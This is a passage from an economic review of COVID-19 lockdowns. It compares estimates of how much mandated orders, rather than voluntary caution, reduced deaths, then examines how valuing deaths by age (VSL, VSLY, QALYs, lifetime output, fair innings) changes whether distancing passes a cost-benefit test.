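Sweden provides the closest test of how cautious people would be without orders, since its government relied mostly on recommendations. In *Macroeconomic dynamics and reallocation in an epidemic*, Krueger, Uhlig and Xie (2022) found that Swedes cut their restaurant spending by half between February and April 2020, while grocery spending rose by about 5 percent as people ate at home instead. Total consumption fell by 10 percent.

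The three economists built this substitution into an SIR model. Their model economy has two sectors of equal size. In the version that best fits Swedish deaths, consumption in one sector carries about 2.3 times the infection risk of the same amount of consumption in the other. People know the risk and move their spending towards the safer sector as infections rise. The model closely follows both of Sweden's 2020 waves. An SIR model without these choices, fitted to the first wave, greatly overpredicts the second.

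Some of that success comes from the weather. Krueger and colleagues had to assume that infection risk was 70 percent lower in summer, and they found that this reduction did more than changes in spending to end the first wave. Behaviour mattered most in the second wave, when spending in the risky sector collapses again in the model. Broad Swedish consumption data show no such collapse, although restaurants did lose much of their trade. Voluntary shifts in spending can clearly slow an epidemic, but this evidence doesn't establish by how much. Krueger and colleagues also warn that leaving people to choose may have led to unnecessary deaths.

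It might, because people's choices can harm others, an effect economists call an externality. *The Macroeconomics of Epidemics* (Eichenbaum, Rebelo and Trabandt, 2020), whose model Krueger and colleagues extended, assumes that people catch the virus partly by shopping and working. Susceptible people cut back on both to protect themselves. Infected people have no such reason to stay at home, and each treats the national infection rate as beyond their control, although together they determine it.

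In the simplest version of the model, private caution reduces US deaths only from 1 million to 890,000, even though consumption in the first year falls by 4.7 percent instead of 0.7 percent. The fuller version adds limited hospital capacity and a chance of a vaccine or treatment. There, the best containment policy deepens the first-year fall in consumption from about 7 percent to 22 percent. It lowers deaths from 0.40 to 0.26 percent of the population, saving roughly half a million lives in the United States, even if no vaccine or treatment ever arrives.

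This is a strong argument for some kind of intervention but a weaker one for general lockdown orders, because Eichenbaum and colleagues also found a much better policy. If the government knew who was infected and kept only those people from working, very few people would die and there would be no meaningful recession. The model may also exaggerate the externality, because it assumes that infected people know they are infected and care only about themselves, whereas many real people with a cough stayed away from their parents. On the other hand, real people often passed on the virus before they knew they had it, and consideration for others prevents that only if people always act as if they might be infectious.

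### Comparing businesses on two sides of a border

Researchers can model how much orders might add to voluntary caution, but measuring it requires places that differ in their orders and little else. Goolsbee and Syverson (2020), in *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion*, looked for such places along state and county borders. Moline and Rock Island, Illinois, were under a stay-at-home order in the spring of 2020, while Davenport and Bettendorf, in the same urban area but across the Mississippi in Iowa, never were. Elsewhere, one side of a border came under an order a week or more before the other.

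Their data come from SafeGraph, a company that tracks the location of about 45 million mobile phones, roughly a tenth of those in the United States. They counted customer visits to 2.25 million businesses in 110 industries from the beginning of March to mid-May 2020. They recorded orders by county because many counties acted before their states did.

Visits to businesses fell by 60 percent, and Goolsbee and Syverson attribute about 7 of those 60 percentage points to legal restrictions. That is about 12 percent of the fall, or nearer 8 percent on the logarithmic scale used in their regression. They compared only businesses in the same commuting zone in the same week and found that an order reduced visits by a little over 7 percent. A simple regression of visits on orders suggests a reduction of about half, which would make orders responsible for most of the fall. But that estimate includes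 the effect of fear, because the spread of the virus both frightened customers and prompted officials to act.

Several checks support the small estimate. It is almost the same whether one side of a border never had an order or the two sides imposed orders at different times. Activity fell by 8 percent when orders began and rose by 5 percent when they ended. Visits fell more where more people had died locally, and customers shifted from the busiest shops to quieter ones in the same industry, as people who feared infection would. Goolsbee and Syverson also found no sign that customers were travelling further to escape an order. Such travel would have exaggerated the order's estimated effect.

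There are reasons to think the true effect was larger, though. An order in Illinois may have frightened people in Iowa as well. *What drives the effectiveness of social distancing in combating COVID-19* notes that households might take a lockdown as a signal of how severe the outbreak is, and Allen's review, discussed below, cites a study in which people responded to stay-at-home orders in neighbouring areas. If people on both sides of a state line react to one side's order, comparing the two sides misses that part of the effect. It also misses the effect of anything that happened on both sides at once, such as a national emergency declaration. And because the data cover customers in shops and restaurants, they are little help in estimating the effect in offices, factories or private parties, where plenty of people caught the virus.

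Orders can also have benefits that the share doesn't measure. Syverson told Chicago Booth that people take precautions only until the inconvenience equals the benefit to themselves, and that this gives governments a sound economic reason to restrict contact further.

### Smaller benefits and smaller costs

The 7 points, which critics of lockdowns often cite as proof that the orders saved few lives, also lower the estimate of what the orders cost. If orders caused only a tenth of the fall in activity, they caused only about a tenth of the lost output. Attributing to orders a tenth of Thunström and colleagues' $12.4 trillion in benefits and $7.2 trillion in costs gives benefits of $1.24 trillion and costs of $0.72 trillion. The net benefit is a tenth of the original estimate but still positive, at about $0.5 trillion.

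With these figures, the orders' costs exceed their benefits if their share of the prevented deaths is less than 58 percent of their share of the total cost (7.2 ÷ 12.4). That could easily be the case, because orders that closed parks or quiet shops imposed costs but prevented few infections, and the people in most danger were often already staying at home. But the orders' share of the prevented deaths could also be larger than their share of the cost, because they restrained people who had little to fear themselves and would otherwise have infected others.

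The orders' share of the economic damage is uncertain. *Japan's voluntary lockdown* reviews the American evidence and cites further studies that found no significant difference in unemployment claims between states that closed schools early and those that closed them late. Goolsbee and Syverson mention a contrary study, by Gupta and co-authors, which attributed 60 percent of the fall in employment to state distancing policies, though it could not rule out that the fall began before the policies did. König and Winkler (2021), in *COVID-19: Lockdowns, Fatality Rates and GDP Growth*, compared 42 countries over the first three quarters of 2020. The death rate, and so fear, played an important role in their simpler regressions, but the strictness of lockdowns mattered more in their panel regressions, which follow each country over time.

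### Allen's ratio of 141 to 1

Douglas Allen, an economist at Simon Fraser University in Canada, made the harshest early assessment of lockdowns. In *Covid Lockdown Cost/Benefits* (Allen, 2021), he reviewed more than 100 studies and concluded that lockdowns had reduced COVID-19 deaths by between zero and 20 percent. He counted over twenty studies that separate ordered from voluntary changes in behavior and wrote that all of them found only marginal effects of orders. This overstates their agreement, since one study he quotes concluded that lockdowns were effective at reducing deaths and that partial lockdowns worked as well as strict ones.

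He then calculated the costs and benefits for Canada in years of life. For the costs, he borrowed a thought experiment from the economist Bryan Caplan, who asked how many months of life the average person would give up to spend the pandemic year without lockdowns. Caplan thought two months was a conservative answer. Two months for each of 37.7 million Canadians is 6.28 million years.

To estimate the benefits, Allen started from the 22,716 Canadians who had died of COVID-19 by 22 March 2021. Their average age was 80, and an 80-year-old Canadian can expect to live another 9.79 years. He assumed that 20 percent more people would have died without lockdowns, which is about 4,540 deaths or 44,400 years of life. Dividing 6.28 million by 44,400 gives a ratio of 141. (The paper's conclusion gives 281, which doesn't match its calculation.) At 50 percent, the highest estimate he thought credible,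 the ratio is 56.

If lockdowns prevented a 20 percent rise in deaths, they fail the cost-benefit test when the average Canadian would have given up more than about ten hours of life to avoid lockdown. If they prevented a 50 percent rise, the break-even value is about 26 hours. A figure of a week or more would exceed both values, but nobody had asked Canadians how much they would give up.

Allen also describes Caplan's question as measuring "the total costs of all covid prevention", but his ratio compares that total with only the deaths that orders prevented. Much of the misery of that year came from the virus and from voluntary caution, which he argues elsewhere accounted for most of the prevention. If orders caused a tenth of the lost contact and were as bad as losing two months of life per person, then at the same rate all the distancing would have been as bad as losing 20 months, though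 the pandemic year lasted only 12. The rate could be higher for the orders, because people first give up the contact they value least and orders take away some of the rest. Still, two months seems far too much to attribute to the orders alone.

His estimate of the benefits is probably too low as well. He applied a percentage to Canada's actual deaths, which were about 600 per million people. Sweden, with light restrictions, had 1,327 per million at about the same date. If Canada without lockdowns had matched Sweden, another 27,000 people would have died, and the ratio would be about 23. Sweden is only a rough guide to what would have happened in Canada, but the example shows that this method makes a policy look less valuable when fewer people die, even if the policy is the reason fewer died. The count also stops in March 2021, so it leaves out lives saved by delaying infection until people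 could get a vaccine.

None of this brings the ratio close to 1 if the two-month figure is accepted. Defenders of lockdowns therefore have to dispute that figure, for which opponents still need to find evidence.

Allen's case against the Imperial College projections has a simpler flaw. He compared deaths up to 30 July 2020 with what he took to be the team's forecast for a lockdown, and found the forecast too high by a factor of 5.9 for the United Kingdom and 7.2 for the United States. But his British figure, 242,593 deaths, matches what Ferguson and colleagues expected from mitigation. For suppression, the policy the country adopted, they had projected at most 39,000 deaths in Great Britain over two years. That was too low, since the United Kingdom had 41,254 by the end of July.

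### Pooling the studies

The most cited estimate of a small effect comes from a meta-analysis, a study that combines the results of others. Herby, Jonung and Hanke (2023), in *Did lockdowns work?*, began with 19,646 studies that might be relevant to lockdowns and deaths. After three rounds of screening, 32 qualified, and the meta-analysis used estimates from 22 of them.

Herby and colleagues reached different estimates from different kinds of study. Some studies relate deaths to a stringency index, which scores each government's restrictions. From these, they concluded that lockdowns in the spring of 2020 reduced COVID-19 deaths by 3.2 percent compared with lighter policies like Sweden's, according to the Institute of Economic Affairs, the free-market think tank in London that published the work. That is about 4,000 deaths in the United States and 6,000 in Europe. From studies of specific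 measures, they estimated a reduction of 10.7 percent, or about 16,000 deaths in the United States and 23,000 in Europe. They called the effect negligible and pointed out that influenza kills about 38,000 Americans in a typical year.

At $10 million per death prevented, the benefit for the United States is between $40 billion and $160 billion. Greenstone and Nigam's estimate of 1.7 million lives saved is more than 100 times the higher count of 16,000, but the two estimates have different baselines and cover different periods. A reduction of 4,000 deaths is 3.2 percent of about 125,000, so the meta-analysis covers only the first wave. It leaves out anyone the spring orders protected until treatments improved or vaccines arrived. The 3.2 percent is also a reduction relative to Swedish-style restrictions, rather than to no restrictions.

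The estimate also depends on what counts as a lockdown. Herby and colleagues include any place with at least one compulsory measure, whether a mask rule or a general order to stay at home. An average over such different policies is a poor guide to the effect of any one of them. Other researchers published a critique of an earlier version, and the three economists answered it in *A reply to "Comment on 'A Literature Review and Meta-Analysis'"* (2023). Fortune (2023) reported doubts about the publisher's credibility, partly because it does not disclose its donors. Those doubts have less force now that the work has appeared in an academic journal, *Public Choice*, as *Were COVID-19 lockdowns worth it?* (Herby, Jonung and Hanke, 2024), which describes the effect as "relatively small" instead of negligible.

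Studies that found large effects often have the opposite weakness. In the best known, from June 2020, Seth Flaxman and colleagues estimated that lockdowns and other measures had saved about 3 million lives in 11 European countries. As Allen reports, the rate of transmission in their model could change only when a government intervened. The model therefore counted any caution people had already begun to show as an effect of the intervention, and attributed most of the estimated effect to the lockdown, which usually came last. Flaxman and colleagues acknowledged that transmission would have fallen somewhat anyway.

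Comparisons within the United States avoid most of this problem. *Relationship among state reopening policies, health outcomes and economic recovery* cites one study in which new cases fell by 30 percent a week after counties imposed lockdowns, and another in which they fell by 37 percent after 15 days. These effects are large, but they cover only cases over a few weeks. A fall in cases in April 2020 prevents deaths only if the people spared do not catch the virus later in the year, or catch it when doctors can treat it better.

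The effect of the orders is hard to estimate in all of these studies because governments imposed them when deaths were rising, or when they expected deaths to rise. Places with strict orders can therefore have high death rates even if the orders work, so raw comparisons settle little. Allen notes that by March 2021 Florida, which had lifted its restrictions the previous September, had 152 deaths per 100,000 people and California had 143. Florida's older population makes the similarity more striking, but the two states also differ in housing, climate and the timing of their outbreaks. Regressions also can't easily measure the effect an order had by changing people's opinion of the danger. If a lockdown led someone to stay at home for months after it ended, most methods count those months as voluntary.

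### Acting a week earlier, and waiting for a vaccine

Orders may have a small effect on average but a large one when well timed. Infections grow exponentially early in an epidemic, so the size of the first wave depends largely on when that growth stops. One American study estimated that locking down a day earlier would have lowered the national death rate by 2.4 percent, which compounds to about 16 percent for a week.

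The UK Covid-19 Inquiry reached a much higher figure in its November 2025 report. Citing modelling, it found that if the lockdown of 23 March 2020 had begun a week earlier, about 23,000 fewer people would have died in England by 1 July, a reduction of 48 percent. It also thought that ministers might have avoided a lockdown if they had introduced distancing and isolation sooner. The figure of 23,000 depends on how much people had already changed their behaviour in the week before the order. One study in Allen's review found that the growth of deaths in the United Kingdom, France, Italy and Spain was slowing before the lockdowns could have affected it. If so, an earlier order would have partly replaced precautions people were already taking, and would have prevented fewer deaths.

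Opinion is still divided. In their 2025 book *In Covid's Wake*, the political scientists Stephen Macedo and Frances Lee found no clear relationship between the strictness of US states' measures and the states' death rates before vaccines were available. This may be because people behaved similarly whatever their state required.

Atkeson and Kissler (2024), with four years of data, take a similar view in *The Impact of Vaccines and Behavior on US Cumulative Deaths from COVID-19*. Blood surveys showed that fewer than 20 percent of Americans had caught the virus by January 2021, and that more than two-thirds received a vaccine before their first infection. Atkeson and Kissler fitted a model to these surveys and to recorded deaths. They then removed the vaccines from the model, followed by the changes in behaviour.

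| Scenario | US deaths, February 2020 to February 2024 |
|---|---|
| Actual behaviour and vaccines | 1.18 million |
| Actual behaviour, no vaccines | 1.98 million |
| No change in behaviour, vaccines from the end of December 2020 | 3.35 million |

They conclude that behaviour and vaccines together saved close to 800,000 lives, the difference between the first two rows. Behaviour alone would only have postponed most infections, and without it most people would have caught the virus in 2020, before vaccines could help them. At $10 million per death, the joint benefit is about $8 trillion. Greenstone and Nigam's estimate is nearly the same, at $7.9 trillion, but they counted deaths prevented by October 2020 and gave no role to vaccines.

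Atkeson and Kissler reject the claim, based on the third row, that behaviour and vaccines saved more than 2 million lives. In that scenario, more than 60,000 people die each day at the peak, and nobody would carry on as normal through that. Their own estimate of 800,000 lives saved avoids this unrealistic baseline, but it doesn't separate the effect of government orders from that of voluntary changes, because the behaviour in the model includes both.

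The delay also surprised epidemiologists. In 2006, Neil Ferguson and colleagues concluded that vaccines against pandemic influenza would have almost no effect in the United States if vaccination began more than 120 days after the first case worldwide. Americans held back COVID-19 for much longer than that. Atkeson and Kissler don't assume they would do so again. In 2020, New Yorkers reacted late despite clear warnings from Italy, while people elsewhere in the country reacted strongly to the deaths in New York. No theory yet predicts which response to expect in the next epidemic.

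## Choosing a value per death when most victims are old

Most of the people social distancing saved were old. The official data that Robinson and colleagues used record 88,243 COVID-19 deaths in the United States from February to the end of May 2020. Of those who died, 80.7 percent were 65 or over, a third were 85 or over, and only 2.5 percent were under 45. But the usual VSL of about $10 million comes mainly from the wages of workers, whose average age is around 40. Analysts had to decide whether to apply that figure to an 85-year-old too, and their decision could determine whether distancing passed the cost-benefit test.

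### Three values for the same deaths

Robinson and colleagues tried three methods, each starting from the VSL that HHS used at the time, $10.63 million at 2019 prices and incomes. The simplest method, which most federal agencies use, applies that value to every death, whatever the victim's age.

Another method gives every year of life the same value, a constant VSLY. A 40-year-old has about 23.3 expected years left after discounting at 3 percent a year, so

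VSLY = $10.63 million ÷ 23.3 years ≈ $455,000

or $455,484 before rounding. People aged 85 or over have about four and a half discounted years left, which makes their VSL $2.03 million. Averaged over everyone who died, the value is $4.47 million per death, equivalent to 9.8 discounted years.

The last method uses an inverse-U curve, in which the VSL rises until middle age and then falls. The curve's shape comes from Aldy and Viscusi's 2008 study, *Adjusting the Value of a Statistical Life for Age and Cohort Effects*, which examined how much extra pay workers of different ages, from 18 to 62, receive for dangerous jobs. Robinson and colleagues had no wage data for older people, so they gave everyone over 62 the value for a 62-year-old. This gives an average of $8.31 million per death.

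| Age | Share of COVID-19 deaths | VSL with a constant VSLY | VSL on the inverse-U curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25 | 0.1% | $12.6 million to $13.9 million | $5.4 million |
| 25–34 | 0.7% | $11.8 million | $8.5 million |
| 35–44 | 1.7% | $10.6 million | $10.6 million |
| 45–54 | 4.8% | $9.2 million | $10.7 million |
| 55–64 | 12.0% | $7.5 million | $8.2 million |
| 65–74 | 20.8% | $5.7 million | $8.2 million |
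| 75–84 | 26.8% | $3.7 million | $8.2 million |
| 85 and over | 33.1% | $2.0 million | $8.2 million |

More than 90 percent of the deaths are in the four oldest groups, where the inverse-U curve is flat at $8.15 million. The $8.31 million average therefore depends almost entirely on the assumption that a 90-year-old's VSL is the same as a 62-year-old's.

The average value per death also depends on a correction for year of birth. In a single year's data, 60-year-old workers were born 20 years before 40-year-old ones and have had lower lifetime incomes, which lowers their VSL for reasons unrelated to age. Aldy and Viscusi's uncorrected estimates fall from $9.7 million at ages 35 to 44 to $3.4 million at ages 55 to 62. Their corrected estimates peak at age 46 and then decline more gradually. Robinson and colleagues reasonably preferred the corrected curve, but they also tried the uncorrected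 one and got an average of $4.18 million, half as much.

Thunström and colleagues valued 1.24 million prevented deaths at $10 million each, for a total of $12.4 trillion, against a cost of $7.2 trillion. Each average can replace the $10 million figure, with the cost unchanged. The last row makes the same substitution using the uncorrected curve.

| Method | Average value per death | Benefit | Net benefit |
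|---|---|---|---|
| One value for all ages | $10.63 million | $13.2 trillion | $6.0 trillion |
| Inverse-U, corrected for year of birth | $8.31 million | $10.3 trillion | $3.1 trillion |
| Constant VSLY | $4.47 million | $5.5 trillion | −$1.7 trillion |
| Inverse-U, uncorrected | $4.18 million | $5.2 trillion | −$2.0 trillion |

So the same distancing produces a large gain or a substantial loss, depending on how the analyst adjusts for age. Thunström and colleagues had described their break-even VSL of $5.85 million as the amount the country was spending per life saved, and had warned that a much lower VSL for older people could reverse their result.

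Inverse-U curves can give very different totals depending on how steeply they fall with age. Greenstone and Nigam used one to get $7.9 trillion, while the one Robinson and colleagues preferred gives $14.6 trillion for the same deaths. A constant VSLY gives almost exactly Greenstone and Nigam's total.

The choice of value per death matters much less when a policy costs little for each death it prevents. Robinson and colleagues also revalued the deaths prevented in a model by Daron Acemoglu and co-authors, in which a lockdown covering all ages saves 8.7 million lives and costs $2.15 trillion. That is about $250,000 per life, so the lockdown's benefits exceed its costs under every method. The 8.7 million looks far too high, though, because it is four times the Imperial College projection for an epidemic without any controls. In the same model, stricter protection for older people prevents deaths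 at a lower economic cost than a uniform lockdown.

### How the VSL changes with age

It seems natural that people with fewer years left would pay less to protect them. But Hammitt shows that economic theory doesn't settle the question. In the standard model,

VSL = (utility if alive − utility if dead) ÷ expected utility cost of spending a dollar

The top of the fraction probably shrinks in old age, because there is less life left to lose. The bottom can shrink too, because spending a dollar can hurt an old person less. A retired person with savings and ten years to live doesn't need to make the money last as long as a 40-year-old does, and is more likely to die within the year anyway and have no use for it. If the bottom shrinks faster than the top, the VSL rises with age.

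A constant VSLY is correct in the special case where people can borrow freely against their future income and discount their future wellbeing at the market rate of interest. They would then spend the same amount every year, and their VSL would be proportional to their discounted life expectancy. But few 20-year-olds can borrow against what they will earn at 45, so most have little to spend on safety. The VSL therefore starts low, rises with income and falls later in life, as in the inverse-U curve.

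Hammitt collected estimates of how many times larger the VSL is at age 40 than at age 75.

| Evidence | VSL at 40 divided by VSL at 75 |
|---|---|
| Five models of spending over a lifetime | 1.9 to 12.5, mostly between 3 and 6.5 |
| Two wage studies (compared with ages near 60, not 75) | 0.9 to 2.1 |
| Four surveys | 1.3 to 2.2 |
| Review of 26 surveys by Alan Krupnick | 1.3 to 1.5 in most of the 14 that found a fall; no significant fall in the other 12 |

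If the value of a statistical life-year (VSLY) is constant, preventing a death at age 40 is worth 3.3 times as much as preventing one at 75 before discounting, because life expectancy is 40.7 years at 40 and 12.3 at 75. Discounting at 3 percent lowers the ratio to about 2.3. Most of the surveys found a smaller decline with age than that, and most of the models predict a larger one.

These ratios give a rough test of the distancing result. Suppose everyone under 65 has a VSL of $10.63 million and everyone older shares a single lower one. The average equals the break-even value of $5.85 million when the older group's VSL is about $4.7 million, a ratio of about 2.3. The benefits of distancing would exceed its costs with every survey estimate in the table, but not with most of the models. The surveys deserve more weight because they record what older people say they would pay, whereas the models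 infer it from assumptions about borrowing and saving.

However, the test is too generous to distancing, because the VSL may keep falling after 75. A constant VSLY also has a ratio of about 2.3 at age 75 and still produces a loss, because it values the third of victims who were 85 or over at only $2 million each. Evidence about that group is scarce. *A Tale of the Tails* (Kniesner and Viscusi, 2024) cites a survey about asthma treatments in which the VSL was $9.4 million at age 66, $4.9 million at 85 and $2.3 million at 92, in 2022 dollars. For the oldest victims, those values mostly lie between the constant VSLY and the flat end of the inverse-U curve. One asthma survey can't establish the right average value per death for COVID-19, but it suggests that a value near the break-even point is quite possible.

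Kniesner and Viscusi also provide good evidence against a constant VSLY. If the VSL were proportional to remaining life expectancy, their average of $12 million at age 40 would imply $17.8 million at age 20 and $6.7 million at age 60. Their estimates from wages are $6.1 million at age 18 and $9.4 million at age 62, so a constant VSLY overstates the VSL of young workers and understates that of older ones. The VSLY they calculate from wages averages $516,000, peaks at $686,000 at age 54, and is higher at 62 than at 39. In another study, the VSLY of smokers aged 55 to 64 was 1.8 times the sample average for men and 1.5 times for women.

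A fairly small increase in the VSLY with age would change the conclusion about distancing. If each year of life that COVID-19 victims lost were worth $596,000 instead of $455,484, an increase of 31 percent, the average value per death would reach $5.85 million.

Robinson and colleagues' average of $4.47 million assumes that victims had a normal life expectancy. But the CDC listed more than one cause for 93 percent of the deaths, so many victims may have had fewer years left than other people of their age. If the value of preventing a death depends on the years lost, the average is too high. Robinson and colleagues also cite research suggesting that people may pay up to twice as much to avoid a risk they dread, do not understand or cannot control. Doubling the average would take it well above the break-even value. Nobody had measured how much of this premium applied to COVID-19, or whether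 it was as large for 80-year-olds as for 40-year-olds.

### The case for one value at every age

W. Kip Viscusi, a Vanderbilt University economist whose estimates underlie much of the evidence on the value of a statistical life (VSL), thinks governments should usually use one value for everyone. In a 2020 *Foreign Affairs* essay, reprinted in Majalla as *What Is a Life Worth?*, he applied $10 million to each of the million or more deaths that federal officials expected distancing to prevent. This gave a benefit of $10 trillion, about half of US GDP, and Viscusi concluded that the restrictions clearly made economic sense.

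He does not claim that people of all ages would pay the same amount. In the written version of a November 2020 address, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Putting Monetary Values on Health Costs of Coronavirus* (2021), he started from a VSL of $11 million and estimated that it falls to $3 million at age 85. Adjusting for age gave an average of $6.3 million per COVID-19 death without discounting, or $5.2 million with future years discounted at 3 percent. The distancing that Thunström and colleagues analyzed would gain about $0.6 trillion at the higher value and lose about $0.8 trillion at the lower one, so the discount rate alone would decide whether it passed.

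Viscusi ignores these differences for the sake of fairness. He wants governments to apply the same exchange rate between money and risk to everyone, which he calls "equitable risk tradeoffs". His best example is income. The VSL rises with income (in many US estimates, by about 0.6 percent for each 1 percent increase), so an analyst who tailored it to the victims would put a lower value on the lives of supermarket workers and bus passengers. These groups faced some of the greatest risks in the pandemic, and Viscusi doubts that anyone would support paying less to protect them.

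Equal treatment is a good argument against tailoring the value of a statistical life (VSL) to every difference in what people would pay for safety. It is less persuasive against tailoring the VSL to age, because everyone who lives long enough is both young and old. A rule that spends more on the safety of 40-year-olds than of 80-year-olds can therefore treat everyone alike over a whole lifetime. The same is not true of a rule that spends more on the safety of the rich, because many poor people are never rich.

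Using one value for all ages is an ethical choice, just as counting years of life is. It also weakens the link between a cost-benefit test and what people would pay. If 85-year-olds would pay $3 million per expected death prevented, a policy that costs $5.85 million per death prevented could pass at a value of $11 million, even though the people it protects would not pay enough to compensate those who bear the cost. Robinson and colleagues describe the same problem with income. A policy whose costs fall on poor people can pass at the average VSL even though they would prefer to keep the money.

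The Food and Drug Administration uses a value of $500,000 per year of life for treatments that briefly extend the lives of terminally ill patients. Kniesner and Viscusi, who defend a uniform value of a statistical life (VSL), agree that the value of a statistical life year (VSLY) suits such cases. In *The global COVID-19 mortality cost report card*, Viscusi accepts that a lower value may be appropriate when a hazard mainly affects people with very little time left. It is unclear whether that description fits an 85-year-old in average health, who has about six years to live.

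The public has reacted badly to explicit discounts for age. In a 2003 analysis of a plan to cut power-station emissions, the EPA reduced the VSL by 37 percent for people aged 65 and over. It took the figure from a British survey, and Zingales reused it in 2020. Newspapers ran headlines such as "Seniors on Sale, 37% off", the pensioners' lobby AARP objected, and the agency dropped the discount. Robinson and colleagues attribute much of this hostility to people mistaking the VSL for the government's price on a person's life. That would explain the headlines, but someone who understands the VSL can still object to spending less on protecting the old.

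During the pandemic, some medical ethicists proposed giving scarce ventilators to younger patients first. Viscusi (2021) objects in *Efficient Ethical Principles for Making Fatal Choices* that this breaks age-discrimination law and replaces patients' own preferences with the ethicists'. He would rather ask how much people would pay in advance to make rationing unnecessary. He estimated that a reserve ventilator with staff would cost about $100,000 a year. If a pandemic has a 1 in 100 chance of occurring each year, that comes to $10 million per pandemic. The ventilator would be worth buying if it saved one life at $11 million, or two at the age-adjusted $5.2 million. One machine might well save two people in a long pandemic, so the case for stockpiling doesn't depend much on the adjustment for age.

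### Pricing lockdown like a medical treatment

British analysts could also take a value from England's health service, which decides which treatments to fund by comparing their cost with the quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs) they provide. A QALY is a year in full health, and a year in poor health counts as a fraction of one. David Miles, Mike Stedman and Adrian Heald applied this approach to the British lockdown in 2020. They counted each death prevented as ten QALYs and valued each QALY at £30,000, the upper end of the usual range for approving a treatment, which gave £300,000 per death.

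*Welfare economics of managing an epidemic*, a review that compares the pandemic studies, reports that their estimates of the net loss ranged from £68 billion to £547 billion. The smaller figure can be reconstructed from the review's 6.58 lives saved per 1,000 people and cost of £2,986 per person, which come to about 440,000 lives and £200 billion for the whole United Kingdom. At £300,000 each, the lives are worth £132 billion, or £68 billion less than the cost. The larger loss requires a cost of at least £547 billion, since saving lives can't have a negative value.

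Even in the best case, lockdown cost £454,000 per life, about one and a half times what Miles and his co-authors would pay. But another British study in the same review, by Robert Rowthorn and Jan Maciejowski, used £2 million per life. At that value, lockdown yields a gain of about £680 billion in the best case. A Cato Institute commentary puts Viscusi's estimate of the British VSL at £5.6 million, which would make the gain larger.

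Using £30,000 per QALY has the advantage of consistency. The health service refuses treatments that would give old people more time if they cost much more than that, so it seems odd for the same government to spend £45,400 per QALY on a lockdown. However, the limit reflects what the health service can afford within a fixed budget, not what people would pay for an extra year of life. The health service uses it to decide which treatments to give up when it approves a new one. In dollars, £30,000 is less than a tenth of the $455,484 that Robinson and colleagues derived from US wages. The government also could not have spent the £200 billion on treatments at £30,000 per QALY instead, because that is more than the health service spends in a year, and it would have run out of treatments at that price.

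Adjusting for quality lowers the estimated value of a policy if the people it saves were already ill or disabled, and Kniesner and Viscusi note that QALYs have fallen out of favour in the United States partly for this reason. The adjustment matters for COVID-19 because so many victims had other illnesses. The US economists James Broughel and Michael Kotrous calculated that the average victim lost 13.8 years of life, but cited an estimate of 6.1 to 10.2 years after adjusting for quality.

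### Counting what the victims would have produced

Broughel and Kotrous (2021), in *The benefits of coronavirus suppression*, valued deaths by lost output instead. They added up what a person of each age would be expected to produce over the rest of their life, including unpaid work such as cooking and childcare, and discounted it at 5 percent a year. The total is $1.7 million for a person aged 25 to 34 and $138,000 for a person aged 85 or over. The average, weighted by the ages of those who died, is $338,000, slightly more than the $321,000 in their June 2020 working paper.

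They found a net benefit of $301 billion to $551 billion for the orders that US states imposed between March and August 2020, even though this value, about 3 percent of the usual VSL, looks far too low for lockdowns to pass a cost-benefit test. They estimated that the orders prevented 940,000 to 1.04 million deaths by subtracting the 160,802 deaths that had occurred by 1 August from the 1.1 to 1.2 million in Ferguson and colleagues' mitigation scenario. They then priced the prevented deaths in three ways.

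| Value per death | Value of deaths prevented |
|---|---|
| $338,000 of lifetime production | $318 billion to $352 billion |
| 6.1 to 10.2 QALYs at $50,000 each | $285 billion to $530 billion |
| VSL of $11.3 million | $10.6 trillion to $11.9 trillion |

The analysis compares these benefits with a cost of $214 billion to $332 billion, based on 42 to 65 days of orders at $5.1 billion a day. The low estimates for production and QALYs alone fall slightly short of the highest cost, but less illness and fewer hospital stays add more than $300 billion in benefits.

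The orders' benefits exceed their costs at such a low value per death only because Broughel and Kotrous assume the orders prevented so many deaths. Their estimate assumes that, without the orders, people other than the sick, their households and the old would have taken few precautions. They acknowledge that if the public would have kept its distance anyway, they have overstated both the benefits and the costs. If the orders prevented only 16,000 deaths, the higher of Herby and colleagues' US estimates, even the low cost estimate of $214 billion would come to about $13 million per death prevented, more than any of the values in the table.

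Broughel and Kotrous give two main reasons in the working paper for avoiding the VSL. First, it is meant for small risks to people nobody can identify in advance, but COVID-19 endangered millions, and the most vulnerable were easy to identify. Second, they argue that the value of a life should reflect what society would pay to save it, not what the person at risk would pay. In the published paper, they add that production is measured in the same terms as lost GDP. They have a point, since an analyst who counts the pleasure of being alive as a benefit of lockdown should also count the months without friends and family as a cost. But the way to correct that imbalance is to add the missing costs rather than leave out most of what people value about being alive.

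Valuing lives by lifetime production could also, in theory, count the death of someone who will consume more than they produce as a benefit, as Broughel and Kotrous concede, and few people would accept that. Their value of $138,000 for people aged 85 or over avoids this, but it still makes saving a 30-year-old worth nearly 13 times as much, for reasons that have little to do with what either person would lose. Courts often use lost earnings to compensate bereaved families, which makes sense, but using them to value preventing deaths leaves out the interests of the person who would die.

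### Fair innings and priority for the worse off

Many people object to using $10 million for every death because of fairness between generations, not because of production or what old people would pay. According to the "fair innings" argument, someone who has reached 80 has already had a full life, so a fair society should give more weight to saving people who have not. *YLL or VSL?* (2020), a post on the blog Economist Writing Every Day, shows how far this can differ from a VSL calculation. Suppose a policy saves six 80-year-olds, each with 8 years left, but causes the death of one 20-year-old with 56 years left. Measured in years of life, the policy fails because it gains 48 years and loses 56. On an inverse-U curve where a 20-year-old and an 80-year-old have the same VSL, it passes easily because it saves six equally valued lives and loses one.

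The post prefers the VSL, but the example shows why the inverse-U curve is a poor way to judge fairness. A 20-year-old's VSL is low because young people have little money, even though they have the most life to lose. Robinson and colleagues' version values a teenager's death at $5.4 million and a 90-year-old's at $8.2 million. Almost nobody who cares about fair innings or equal treatment would choose those values.

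Matthew Adler, a law professor at Duke University, argues in *Rethinking Benefit-Cost Analysis for COVID-19* (2020) that the VSL's ethical foundations make it an insufficient tool for judging pandemic policy. He develops the case in *What should we spend to save lives in a pandemic?* (2020). Because the VSL is the rate at which a person would trade money for a lower risk of death, it is higher for rich people than for poor people facing the same danger. Adler would instead convert a policy's effects on incomes and lifespans into changes in people's wellbeing, then add those up with a social welfare function.

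A utilitarian function simply adds up everyone's lifetime wellbeing. A prioritarian one gives extra weight to gains for people who are worse off:

W = Σ g(uᵢ)

Here uᵢ is the wellbeing of person i over their whole life, and g is a function that rises more and more slowly, such as a square root. Someone who dies at 40 has had much less wellbeing than someone who dies at 75, so an extra year for the person who would die at 40 counts for more. The fair innings idea follows from this without a fixed age when a person's turn is over.

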